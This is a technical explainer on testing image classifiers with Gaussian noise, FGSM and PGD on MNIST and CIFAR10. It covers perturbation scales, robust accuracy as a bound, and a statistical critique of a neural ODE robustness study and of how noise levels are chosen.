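# Testing image classifiers with Gaussian noise and FGSM on MNIST and CIFAR10: how perturbation sizes are chosen, and why one attack cannot rank models

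## Random noise, FGSM and the meaning of robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Its accuracy is the share of test pictures it sorts correctly, and its robustness is how much of that accuracy remains after small changes to the pictures. Robustness became a busy research field after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that networks with excellent test accuracy misclassify pictures that differ only very slightly from ones they classify correctly. Researchers call the misclassified pictures adversarial examples.

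Two robustness tests that need little compute appear in many papers. One adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel. The other is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a quick way to produce adversarial examples. FGSM moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, with each pixel's direction computed from the network itself. Papers report accuracy on the perturbed images and often call the network with the higher accuracy more robust.

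Research on neural ODEs is a good example of this practice. A neural ODE is a network whose middle layers are replaced by the numerical solution of a learned differential equation, dz/dt = f(z, t). The image's features are the initial value z(0), and the output is the solution at a later time T. Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that these networks kept more accuracy than ordinary convolutional networks of similar size under both Gaussian noise and FGSM, and concluded that they are more robust. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the two accuracies measure.

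### Two datasets, two pixel scales

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. A value of 0 means background and 255 means full ink. The original scans were pure black and white, and grey levels appeared only when software resized the digits and smoothed their edges. Most of the 784 values are therefore at or near 0 or 255, and Goodfellow and colleagues call the images "essentially binary". The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, which matters to anyone who attacks only part of the test set to save time.

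CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has one byte each for red, green and blue, so an image has 3,072 values. Pixel values in photographs fall in the middle of the brightness range as well as at its ends. The MNIST and CIFAR10 test sets each have 10,000 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

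Pixels are stored as bytes from 0 to 255, and most software divides them by 255 so that they lie in [0,1]. On that scale a noise level of 100 becomes 100/255, about 0.39, and a change of 8 becomes 8/255, about 0.031. Authors freely mix the two conventions. Yan and colleagues list noise levels of 50, 75 and 100 for MNIST in the same table as FGSM sizes of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR10. On the same scale, the CIFAR10 change is about a tenth of the MNIST change.

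The meaning of a perturbation size also depends on whether the inputs are normalised. Many networks expect inputs with an average subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch library, uses 0.1307 and 0.3081 as these constants for MNIST. A step of 0.3 in normalised units would change a pixel by only 0.092 on the [0,1] scale, so the tutorial's code undoes the normalisation before it attacks. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox of attacks, avoids the confusion by dividing every distance by the width of the allowed pixel range.

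### Measuring the size of a change

Write x for the original image, x′ for the disturbed one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, a list with one entry per pixel value. Two measures of its size matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The two norms can rank a pair of changes differently. Turning one MNIST pixel from background to full ink gives 1 in both norms, whereas shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives 0.3 in ℓ∞ but 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in ℓ2. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, acknowledges this limitation for every distance of this kind.

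A perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make, in a stated norm and on a stated pixel scale. Here, ε is the budget in the ℓ∞ norm with pixels in [0,1]. The images within the budget form the "ball" around the original image x. For ℓ∞ this ball is a box, because each pixel has its own interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, cut off at 0 and 1. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state the assumption behind the budget in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which is that a change this small does not alter the image's true class, so a changed answer is the classifier's mistake.

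### Adding Gaussian noise

The noise test draws an independent random number z_i from the standard normal distribution for each pixel value, multiplies it by σ and adds it to the image:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + \sigma z).$$

Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the result is still an image. Before clipping, about two thirds of the changes are smaller than σ, and the rest have no upper limit. The ℓ2 length of the noise is close to σ√d for an image with d values, or about 11 for MNIST with σ = 100/255.

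On MNIST, clipping changes the noise considerably. For a background pixel at 0, half of the draws are negative, and clipping returns the pixel to 0. The other half brighten it, so the noise that reaches the network no longer has a mean of zero. At σ = 100/255, it raises background pixels by about 0.16 on average. Two tests with the same σ therefore differ if only one of them uses clipping.

### Deriving FGSM

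Attacks try to increase the loss L, which training minimizes, because it changes gradually with the pixels. Accuracy on a single image is either 1 or 0, and a tiny change to a pixel almost never affects it. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A higher loss means a lower p, but the network can still classify the image correctly. With ten classes, the correct one can rank first with a probability of only 0.11.

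Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so that g_i gives the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value i rises. For a small perturbation, calculus gives the first-order approximation

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

L(x) is fixed, so the attacker wants the largest possible sum subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i. The limit applies to each pixel separately and the sum has one term per pixel, so each term can be maximised by itself. If g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = +ε, and if g_i is negative it is −ε. Hence

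$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

and the predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the |g_i|. Chan (2020) follows the same route in lecture slides: linearise the loss, then maximise it under the ℓ∞ limit.

Suppose a three-pixel image x = (0.30, 0.50, 0.95) has gradient g = (2, −0.5, 0.1), and ε = 0.1. The signs of the gradient are +, −, +, so δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in loss is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.26. The sizes of the gradient entries do not affect the step, so the third pixel moves as far as the first although it contributes a twentieth as much to the predicted rise. Adding δ gives (0.40, 0.40, 1.05), and clipping brings the last value back to 1. Random signs would match this combination one time in eight. An MNIST image has about 10²³⁶ possible combinations of signs, and FGSM picks one after a single gradient computation.

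For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, no perturbation in the box increases the loss more than the one FGSM finds. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is not linear, so the gradient describes its loss accurately only near x, but FGSM moves all the way to a corner of the box in a single step.

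Accuracy under attack also depends heavily on ε. Inkawhich attacked an ordinary MNIST network whose accuracy fell from 98.73% without an attack to 90.59% at ε = 0.1, 55.79% at 0.2 and 16.54% at 0.3.

### Many small steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single stride with a series of short ones and computes a new gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}))\big).$$

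Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside its allowed interval to the nearest endpoint. The attack increases the loss, despite the "descent" in its name. PGD with one step of size ε from the original image is the same as FGSM.

In the three-pixel example with α = 0.05, PGD's first step gives (0.35, 0.45, 1.00). If the gradient for the second pixel is positive there and stays positive, as can happen when the loss is curved, PGD then increases that pixel and reaches (0.40, 0.60, 1.00) after three more steps. This puts the second pixel at the opposite end of its interval from where FGSM left it.

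Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST at ε = 0.3 with 40 steps of size 0.01, starting from a random point in the box, and sometimes repeated the search from 20 such points. They also used PGD for adversarial training, which means training a network on images that an attack has just produced against its current version.

Even PGD's results depend on its settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove that dependence. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, three that use gradients and one that searches at random without them, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust models, adopted it as the standard test and also invited outside evaluations with attacks tailored to a particular model.

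### Robust accuracy is a minimum

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. For a classifier f and n test images x_j with correct labels y_j,

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\,\in\,B_\varepsilon(x_j)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j+\delta)=y_j\big],$$

where the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and B_ε(x_j) contains every perturbation that respects the budget and keeps the pixels in [0,1]. The minimum makes the definition strict. One bad point anywhere in the box turns an image's score to 0, however many good points surround it.

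Nobody can try every point in a box with 784 dimensions, let alone 3,072. An attack tries a few. For each image it returns one perturbation, and attacked accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after it:

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j+\delta_j^{\text{attack}})=y_j\big].$$

The attack's perturbation lies in the box, so each image's score under R, which is the minimum over the box, is at most its score under A. Therefore R(ε) ≤ A(ε). A successful attack proves that an error exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule out errors at points it didn't try. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, state the same relation in terms of loss, where the risk measured with any one attack is a lower bound on the true risk. They call the gap between the two the model's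 "obscurity" to that attack.

One adversarially trained MNIST network shows the bound coming down as the search gets harder. The network and the budget, ε = 0.3, are the same in every row of these results from Mądry and colleagues:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starting points | 90.4% |
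| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starting points | 89.3% |

Each accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, so the lowest is the closest to it. Croce and Hein later got a version of this network down to 88.50% with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is strong partly because it combines results image by image. If one attack causes errors on images 1 to 3 out of ten and another on images 3 to 5, each leaves 70% accuracy, but together they show that robust accuracy is at most 50%.

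Only a proof can bound robust accuracy from below. For some networks, special methods can certify that a given image has no adversarial example in its box. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on one such network, an MNIST model trained by Zhang and colleagues. At ε = 0.3, the model's verified accuracy is 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. Its robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which differ by 64 test images. Under the attack in the original paper, its accuracy had been 96.38%. Most models have no certificate, so their robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to their accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

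Robust accuracy also depends on which images are counted. Inkawhich divides by all test images, so an image the network already misclassified counts as an error. Yan and colleagues measure accuracy only on images the network classified correctly before the perturbation. If a network has 80% ordinary accuracy, a robust accuracy of 50% by Yan and colleagues' measure is 40% by Inkawhich's.

### Noise accuracy is an average

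Noise accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly after random noise of a given σ. Its definition has an expectation where robust accuracy has a minimum:

$$N(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[f(\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x_j+\sigma z))=y_j\big]\Big].$$

An image that is classified correctly in 98 of 100 noise draws contributes 0.98 to this average, but it contributes nothing to robust accuracy if at least one of the two failures lies in the box of perturbations the attacker is allowed. If every test image is like this, the network has a noise accuracy of 98% and a robust accuracy of 0%. A second network might classify 90% of the images correctly everywhere in the box and the other 10% incorrectly everywhere in it. Its noise accuracy and robust accuracy are both 90%, provided the noise stays inside the box.

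More sampling does not close this gap. With one noise draw for each of 10,000 test images, we can already estimate the average to within about a percentage point, and further draws only make that estimate more precise. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an adversary who searches for one may find it directly.

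Gaussian noise can also exceed the attacker's perturbation limit. At σ = 100/255, roughly 22% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image change by more than 0.3 even after clipping, so practically every noisy image lies outside the box for ε = 0.3. A network could classify every image inside that box correctly and still misclassify the noisy ones. The inequality between attacked accuracy and robust accuracy therefore does not apply to noise, and N(100/255) is neither an upper nor a lower bound on R(0.3).

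## The neural ODE study that used σ = 100/255, FGSM-0.3 and FGSM-0.5

Yan and colleagues presented their study at ICLR 2020. They wanted to know whether a neural ODE makes a classifier more robust to perturbed images, so they built pairs of networks that differ only in their middle section.

### Two networks with one different block

In both MNIST networks, two convolutional layers turn the image into features, a middle block transforms the features, and a last layer computes ten class scores. In the ordinary convolutional network (CNN), the middle block is a residual block, which adds its input z to the output f(z) of two more layers. In the neural ODE version, called ODENet, two layers of the same shape compute the derivative f(z, t), with the time t as an extra input channel. Each network has about 140,000 parameters.

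ODENet solves its equation with Euler's method, the simplest numerical solver, from time 0 to time 1 in steps of 0.1:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + 0.1\, f(z_k, t_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 9.$$

Each image therefore passes through f ten times in ODENet and once in the CNN. ODENet does more computation with the same number of parameters, and this difference matters.

Yan and colleagues trained both designs for the same number of epochs, with the same learning rates and the same penalty on large weights. They trained each network with three random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. All the networks reached about 99.5% accuracy on clean MNIST images. The table below covers the networks trained only on clean images. They also trained others on noisy images and on FGSM images. Each accuracy is a percentage of the images that the network classified correctly before the perturbation.

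| MNIST test | CNN | ODENet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 50 | 98.1 ± 0.7 | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Noise, σ = 75 | 85.8 ± 4.3 | 90.6 ± 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Noise, σ = 100 | 56.4 ± 5.6 | 73.2 ± 8.6 | 16.8 |
| FGSM-0.15 | 63.4 ± 2.3 | 83.5 ± 0.9 | 20.1 |
| FGSM-0.3 | 24.0 ± 8.9 | 42.1 ± 2.4 | 18.1 |
| FGSM-0.5 | 8.3 ± 3.2 | 14.3 ± 2.1 | 6.0 |

ODENet is more accurate in every row. Under noise, the gap is negligible at σ = 50 and becomes large only at σ = 100. At FGSM-0.5, both designs are close to the 10% accuracy expected from guessing.

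Yan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), contains the same study, with the noise levels written as 50/255, 75/255 and 100/255. The accuracies are identical to those in the conference paper, so the paper's σ = 100, on the 0–255 scale, is the same noise as σ = 100/255 in the thesis.

### Much smaller perturbations on CIFAR10

For CIFAR10, the study used Gaussian noise with σ = 15/255 and 20/255, and FGSM steps of 8/255 and 10/255. The stronger noise is a fifth of the strongest MNIST noise, and the larger FGSM step, about 0.039, is less than a twelfth of the largest MNIST step. The networks were small, with five convolutional layers and one linear layer, and were again trained only on clean images. The table includes TisODE, the study's modified neural ODE, which drops the time input and adds a training penalty on any movement of the state after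 the output time T.

| CIFAR10 test | CNN | ODENet | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 15/255 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Noise, σ = 20/255 | 57.6 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| FGSM-8/255 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| FGSM-10/255 | 18.4 | 26.0 | 26.8 |

The order is the same as on MNIST, but ODENet's lead under noise is only 2.4 and 3.0 points. The paper lists no standard deviations for CIFAR10, so readers can't tell whether a lead that small would hold with different seeds. On SVHN, which contains small colour photographs of house numbers, the reported standard deviations under noise range from 0.7 to 3.9 points. If the CIFAR10 results had a standard deviation of 2 points, with three networks of each type, the standard error of a gap would be 1.6 points, and a 2.4-point lead would be weak evidence of a real difference.

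### What three seeds can support

The 16.8-point gap at σ = 100 on MNIST comes from three networks of each design, and the three ODENets differ a lot among themselves. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that they have equal spread, divides the gap by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{73.2-56.4}{\sqrt{8.6^2/3 + 5.6^2/3}} = \frac{16.8}{5.93} \approx 2.84.$$

Welch's t-test gives about 3.4 degrees of freedom and a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. If the two designs had the same average accuracy over all possible seeds, about 6% of experiments like this one would still show a gap at least this large. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly −1 to 34 points. These figures assume that the authors computed standard deviations with n − 1 in the denominator. Some common software divides by n by default, and in that case p is about 0.09.

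The same calculation gives p ≈ 0.33 at σ = 50 and 0.30 at σ = 75. For FGSM it gives 0.002 at ε = 0.15 and about 0.06 at both 0.3 and 0.5. Of the six MNIST gaps, only the one at ε = 0.15 is significant at the usual 5% level. All six gaps are in the same direction, but they don't count as six separate confirmations because the same six networks produced them all, and a lucky set of seeds would affect every row.

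The t-test also assumes that accuracies follow a bell curve across seeds, which can't be checked with three values. A permutation test avoids this assumption, but there are only 20 ways to split six accuracies into two groups of three. Even if every ODENet beat every CNN, the two-sided p-value could not fall below 2/20, or 0.10. More test images would not help, because with 10,000 of them the sampling error of each accuracy is already at most half a point. With five seeds per design and the same means and spreads, however, p would be about 0.008.

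On SVHN at σ = 35, ODENet scored 78.2 ± 2.1 and the CNN 60.9 ± 3.9, for which Welch's test gives p ≈ 0.006. ODENet therefore probably keeps more accuracy under this kind of noise. But the test can only show whether average accuracy under a particular perturbation differs between the designs. A low p-value for noise or FGSM would give no information about errors that those perturbations fail to find.

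### Counting only the images that were right to begin with

The study scores each network only on the images it classified correctly before the attack, as Yan states in the thesis, so each network has its own test set. Suppose network A classifies 9,000 of 10,000 clean images correctly and 5,000 of them after an attack, while network B classifies 6,000 correctly and 4,500 of them after the attack. A scores 56% and B scores 75%, although A classifies 500 more attacked images correctly. The rule also favours B because images close to a network's decision boundary are the easiest to push across it, and a network with many clean errors has already had many of its difficult images excluded.

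On MNIST, converting these accuracies to shares of all test images hardly changes them. Every network has clean accuracy near 99.5%, so 73.2 and 56.4 become 72.8 and 56.1. On CIFAR10 the conversion could change the ranking, and the study does not report the clean accuracies needed to check. If the CNN had 78% clean accuracy and ODENet 75%, the shares of all test images classified correctly both before and after noise of 15/255 would be 54.8% for the CNN and 54.5% for ODENet, reversing their order. Reversing the order under FGSM-8/255 would take a larger difference, with the CNN's clean accuracy 28% higher than ODENet's in relative terms, for example 77% against 60%.

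### Most of the FGSM gap disappears at equal depth

In an appendix, Yan and colleagues matched the amount of computation as well as the number of parameters. They halved ODENet's step to 0.05, so that it evaluated f 20 times, and they repeated the CNN's residual block 20 times with shared weights. ODENet still came out ahead, but by much less:

| MNIST test | CNN, 20 repeats | ODENet, 20 steps | Gap | Gap before matching |
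|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-0.15 | 81.9 | 87.5 | 5.6 | 20.1 |
| FGSM-0.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| PGD-0.2 | 4.8 | 11.8 | 7.0 | not reported |

Reusing its block was enough to roughly double the CNN's accuracy at FGSM-0.3, from 24.0% to 49.7%. The paper reports no standard deviations for this experiment. In the main experiment, the variation across seeds implies a standard error of 5.3 points for the FGSM-0.3 gap, so a difference of 3.7 points is well within one standard error.

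The matched CNN also resembles a neural ODE. A residual block computes z + f(z), which is an Euler step of length 1, so 20 blocks with shared weights approximate the solution of a differential equation from time 0 to time 20 in coarse steps. The two matched networks differ mainly in step length and in whether f receives the time as an input. Repeating the same block therefore looks like a better explanation for most of the original FGSM gap than any property specific to continuous equations.

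PGD with a budget of 0.2 left ODENet with 11.8% accuracy, while FGSM with the larger budget of 0.3 left it with 53.4%. The PGD results show that neither network has much robust accuracy at 0.2, and neither can have more at 0.3.

### Curves that never cross

The study called the robustness of neural ODEs intrinsic and recommended them as a building block for robust networks. Its explanation starts from a standard theorem that two solutions with different starting points never meet if f is continuous in time and does not change too abruptly with z.

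With a one-dimensional state, the theorem traps each solution between its neighbours. Let z₁ start between z₂ and z₃, and let z̃₁ be a slightly perturbed copy of z₁ that also starts between them. Neither can cross a neighbour, so at the output time

$$|\tilde z_1(T) - z_1(T)| \le |z_3(T) - z_2(T)|.$$

Yan and colleagues argued that a CNN has no such bound.

In one dimension the theorem preserves the order of the solutions, but it doesn't keep them close, because nothing limits the right-hand side of the equation. For example, dz/dt = 5z with T = 1 multiplies every distance by e⁵ ≈ 148. Two nearly identical inputs, 0.01 and −0.01, therefore end at 1.48 and −1.48, although their curves never cross.

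In two or more dimensions, two solution curves can't trap a third between them, because it can go around them, and the features inside the MNIST network have about ten thousand coordinates. A closed surface drawn around the starting point and carried along by the flow still encloses the solution later, but this doesn't limit how far the flow can stretch the surface. Under dz₁/dt = 5z₁ and dz₂/dt = −5z₂, a circle of radius 0.01 centered at the origin becomes, by t = 1, an ellipse that is extremely thin along z₂ but reaches 1.48 along z₁, which is the only direction an attacker needs.

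Gronwall's inequality, which Yan and colleagues give in their appendix, limits how much a perturbation can grow in any dimension. If C is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can magnify a difference between two states, then a perturbation grows by a factor of at most e^{CT}. They acknowledged that C is very difficult to bound directly. A residual block has a similar bound of 1 + C, which is tighter for the same f and T = 1. With C = 5, the residual block can magnify a perturbation at most 6 times, ten Euler steps at most 58 times, and the exact solution at most 148 times. These are worst cases, and training will give the two designs different values of C, but the bounds give no reason to expect that using a continuous equation will in itself make a model robust.

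TisODE's derivation has a similar gap. Its penalty limits the output change for a perturbed state that lies on the original image's solution curve. That curve is one-dimensional, in a space of about ten thousand dimensions, and an attacker has no reason to stay on it. TisODE may well keep more accuracy than ODENet, but the derivation does not explain why.

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) later measured the stretching directly in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, using neural ODEs trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in the plane. For each starting point they computed the finite-time Lyapunov exponent λ, where e^{λT} is the factor by which a tiny perturbation in the worst direction grows by time T. In one of their models the equation does not depend on time, so paths cannot cross even in the plane itself, but the exponent still had a ridge of high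 values along the boundary between the classes. A classifier needs this stretching to push the two groups apart, and points beside the boundary separate fastest. They also noted that two inputs on the same path can receive different classes, because the prediction depends only on each input's position at time T. Their experiments are two-dimensional, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its size in an image classifier.

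In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) replace the Lipschitz constant with a sharper quantity. For the equation dx/dt = s(Ax + b), where s is the activation function, they bound the growth of a perturbation by e^{δT}. The exponent δ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA, maximised over the diagonal matrices D that the slopes of s allow. If δ is negative, all solutions converge towards each other, while a large positive δ means small changes can grow a lot. Standard training does not generally keep δ moderate, so they change A by the smallest amount that brings δ down to a chosen value, then retrain the other layers.

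Their unmodified neural ODE is a useful test of whether neural ODEs are intrinsically robust. It obeys the non-crossing theorem, but its MNIST accuracy fell from 97.7% on clean images to 14.3% under FGSM at ε = 0.10 and 6.2% at 0.12. Yan and colleagues' ODENet still had 83.5% accuracy at 0.15. The networks differ in several ways, including the weaker one's lack of convolutional layers, and those differences evidently affect robustness far more than whether the curves cross.

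### Similar tests in 2025 and 2026

De Marinis and colleagues nevertheless repeat the non-crossing explanation in their review of earlier work, and their own comparison relies on even fewer types of attack. They ran only single-step attacks, FGSM and the fast gradient method (FGM), which steps along the gradient itself with a fixed ℓ2 length. The largest perturbations were 0.12 for FGSM and 1.8 for FGM on MNIST, and 0.006 and 0.21 on CIFAR10. At FGSM-0.12 on MNIST, their stabilised network scored 46.9%, against 44.0% for the best of three competing neural ODE designs. Each figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could easily lower one network's accuracy by more than three points and not the other's. They also selected δ separately for each attack size, so the accuracies in one row of their results can belong to different networks.

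Single-step tests also appear outside the neural ODE literature. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that hardens a deployed classifier. The paper uses PGD with budgets from 0.15 to 0.30 for adversarial training but evaluates only with FGSM, a weaker attack, at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. One evaluation computes the FGSM images on the hardened model, and the other transfers them from the original model.

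Adding PGD to the list does not guarantee a sound comparison. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, compared three well-known image networks under Gaussian noise, FGSM and PGD, with ε between 0.001 and 0.5. They reported only the lowest and highest accuracy over that range. These are the lowest values on MNIST, in percent:

| Network | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD |
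|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 24.68 | 33.24 | 21.23 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.13 | 10.22 | 69.62 |
| ResNet50 | 7.31 | 36.94 | 31.89 |

MobileNet is far ahead under noise and PGD but last under FGSM. John and Behmanush concluded that it performs well on MNIST under almost all attacks. But robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because the larger box of allowed perturbations contains the smaller one, so the FGSM results show that MobileNet's robust accuracy is at most 10.22% at the largest ε tested. PGD left accuracy at 69.62%, which means it missed most of the errors that FGSM found in a single step. One common cause is a step size so small that the attack never reaches the edge of the box, but the paper doesn't report the step size or the number of steps.

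Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, calls FGSM the most widely used adversarial evaluation method and makes it the main gradient-based test in a security audit of medical prediction models. Other studies test more broadly. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) compared neural ODEs on MNIST under Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, FGSM and PGD, and *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) used ten corruptions and attacks on CIFAR10.

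## How the size of the Gaussian noise is chosen

Yan and colleagues used much stronger noise on MNIST than on CIFAR10. They chose Gaussian noise because it is very common in models of image degradation, but they gave no reason for the sizes. Researchers generally take the standard deviation, σ, from research on image denoising, from a published set of corrupted images, or from trial runs that show where accuracy starts to fall.

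### Levels from image denoising

Researchers who study denoising, the recovery of a clean picture from a noisy one, usually add Gaussian noise to clean photographs and give its σ on the 0–255 scale. Dabov, Foi and colleagues (2006), in *Image denoising with block-matching and 3D filtering*, presented an early version of BM3D, which groups similar patches of an image and filters them together. The noise levels they used included 35, 50 and 100. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, trained their denoising network DnCNN at 15, 25 and 50 and compared it with BM3D at the same levels. They also trained a version for any level from 0 to 55.

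Some of the noise levels in the neural ODE study may have come from image denoising. For ImgNet10, a set of 128 × 128 photographs in ten classes, the study uses levels of 10, 15 and 25. The denoising chapter of Yan's thesis uses the same values, though this could be a coincidence.

A noise level that is sensible for denoising can be too high for classifying small images. Zhang and colleagues point out that a denoiser usually needs to use a larger patch when noise is high. They give BM3D's effective patch size at σ = 25 as 49 × 49 pixels, which is larger than a whole CIFAR10 image (32 × 32).

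### Levels from corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. These are the test images of CIFAR10 and of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog, each at five severities. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of their code, which gives these values of σ for Gaussian noise on the [0,1] scale:

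| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 images (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Same, on the 0–255 scale | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| Large images (ImageNet-C) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Same, on the 0–255 scale | 20 | 31 | 46 | 66 | 97 |

The two CIFAR10 noise levels in the neural ODE study, 15 and 20, almost exactly match CIFAR-10-C severities 2 and 3. The study's highest MNIST level, 100, is about four times the highest CIFAR-10-C level and slightly above the highest ImageNet-C level. The benchmark code adds weaker noise to small images than to large ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the benchmark paper, reports that corruption robustness on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger images.

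MNIST has no equivalent table. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) has 15 corruptions of the MNIST test set, but Gaussian noise is not one of them, so it provides no σ to cite. Its rule for setting severity would also work for Gaussian noise. Mu and Gilmer made each corruption strong enough to cause errors but weak enough that a person could still recognise the digit, and they checked that the digits were recognisable by looking at the images.

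### Levels from trial runs

The strongest noise in the neural ODE study varies fivefold between datasets, but the ordinary CNN's accuracy under it varies much less:

| Dataset | Strongest σ | CNN accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 56.4 |
| SVHN | 35 | 60.9 |
| ImgNet10 | 25 | 40.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 20 | 57.6 |

We would expect this if someone had raised the noise on each dataset until the CNN got about half the images wrong. Yan and colleagues don't say they did this, but it would be reasonable, since a test can't distinguish the networks if they all score 99% or all guess at random.

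The drawback is that the author then picks the test partly by its result. Because ODENet's lead on MNIST is large only at σ = 100, a paper that tested a single noise level could have reported a tie or a large win, depending on the level it used. Choosing σ on separate validation images, using only the baseline network, would remove most of this freedom.

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) wanted the noise in *Random Mask* to be of about the same scale as adversarial perturbations, so they tested CIFAR10 networks at ten values of σ from 1 to 32 and plotted accuracy against σ.

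### The length of the noise

The ℓ2 length of the noise, close to σ√d for an image with d values, allows a comparison across datasets. The formula holds because each z_i has mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma z\|_2^2 = \sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[z_i^2] = \sigma^2 d.$$

The length of the noise vector hardly varies between draws when it has hundreds or thousands of values. The standard deviation of the length is about σ/√2, so at σ = 100/255 on MNIST nearly all draws have a length between 10.4 and 11.5.

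| Test | σ | d | σ√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50/255 | 784 | 5.5 |
| MNIST | 100/255 | 784 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 20/255 | 3,072 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 0.10 | 3,072 | 5.5 |

The CIFAR10 noise at σ = 20/255 is a fifth of the strongest MNIST noise in σ but two fifths of it in length, because a CIFAR10 image has almost four times as many values. Noise of the same length is not equally difficult on both datasets. The CNN in the neural ODE study kept 98.1% accuracy on MNIST with noise of length 5.5, but only 57.6% on CIFAR10 with noise of length 4.3.

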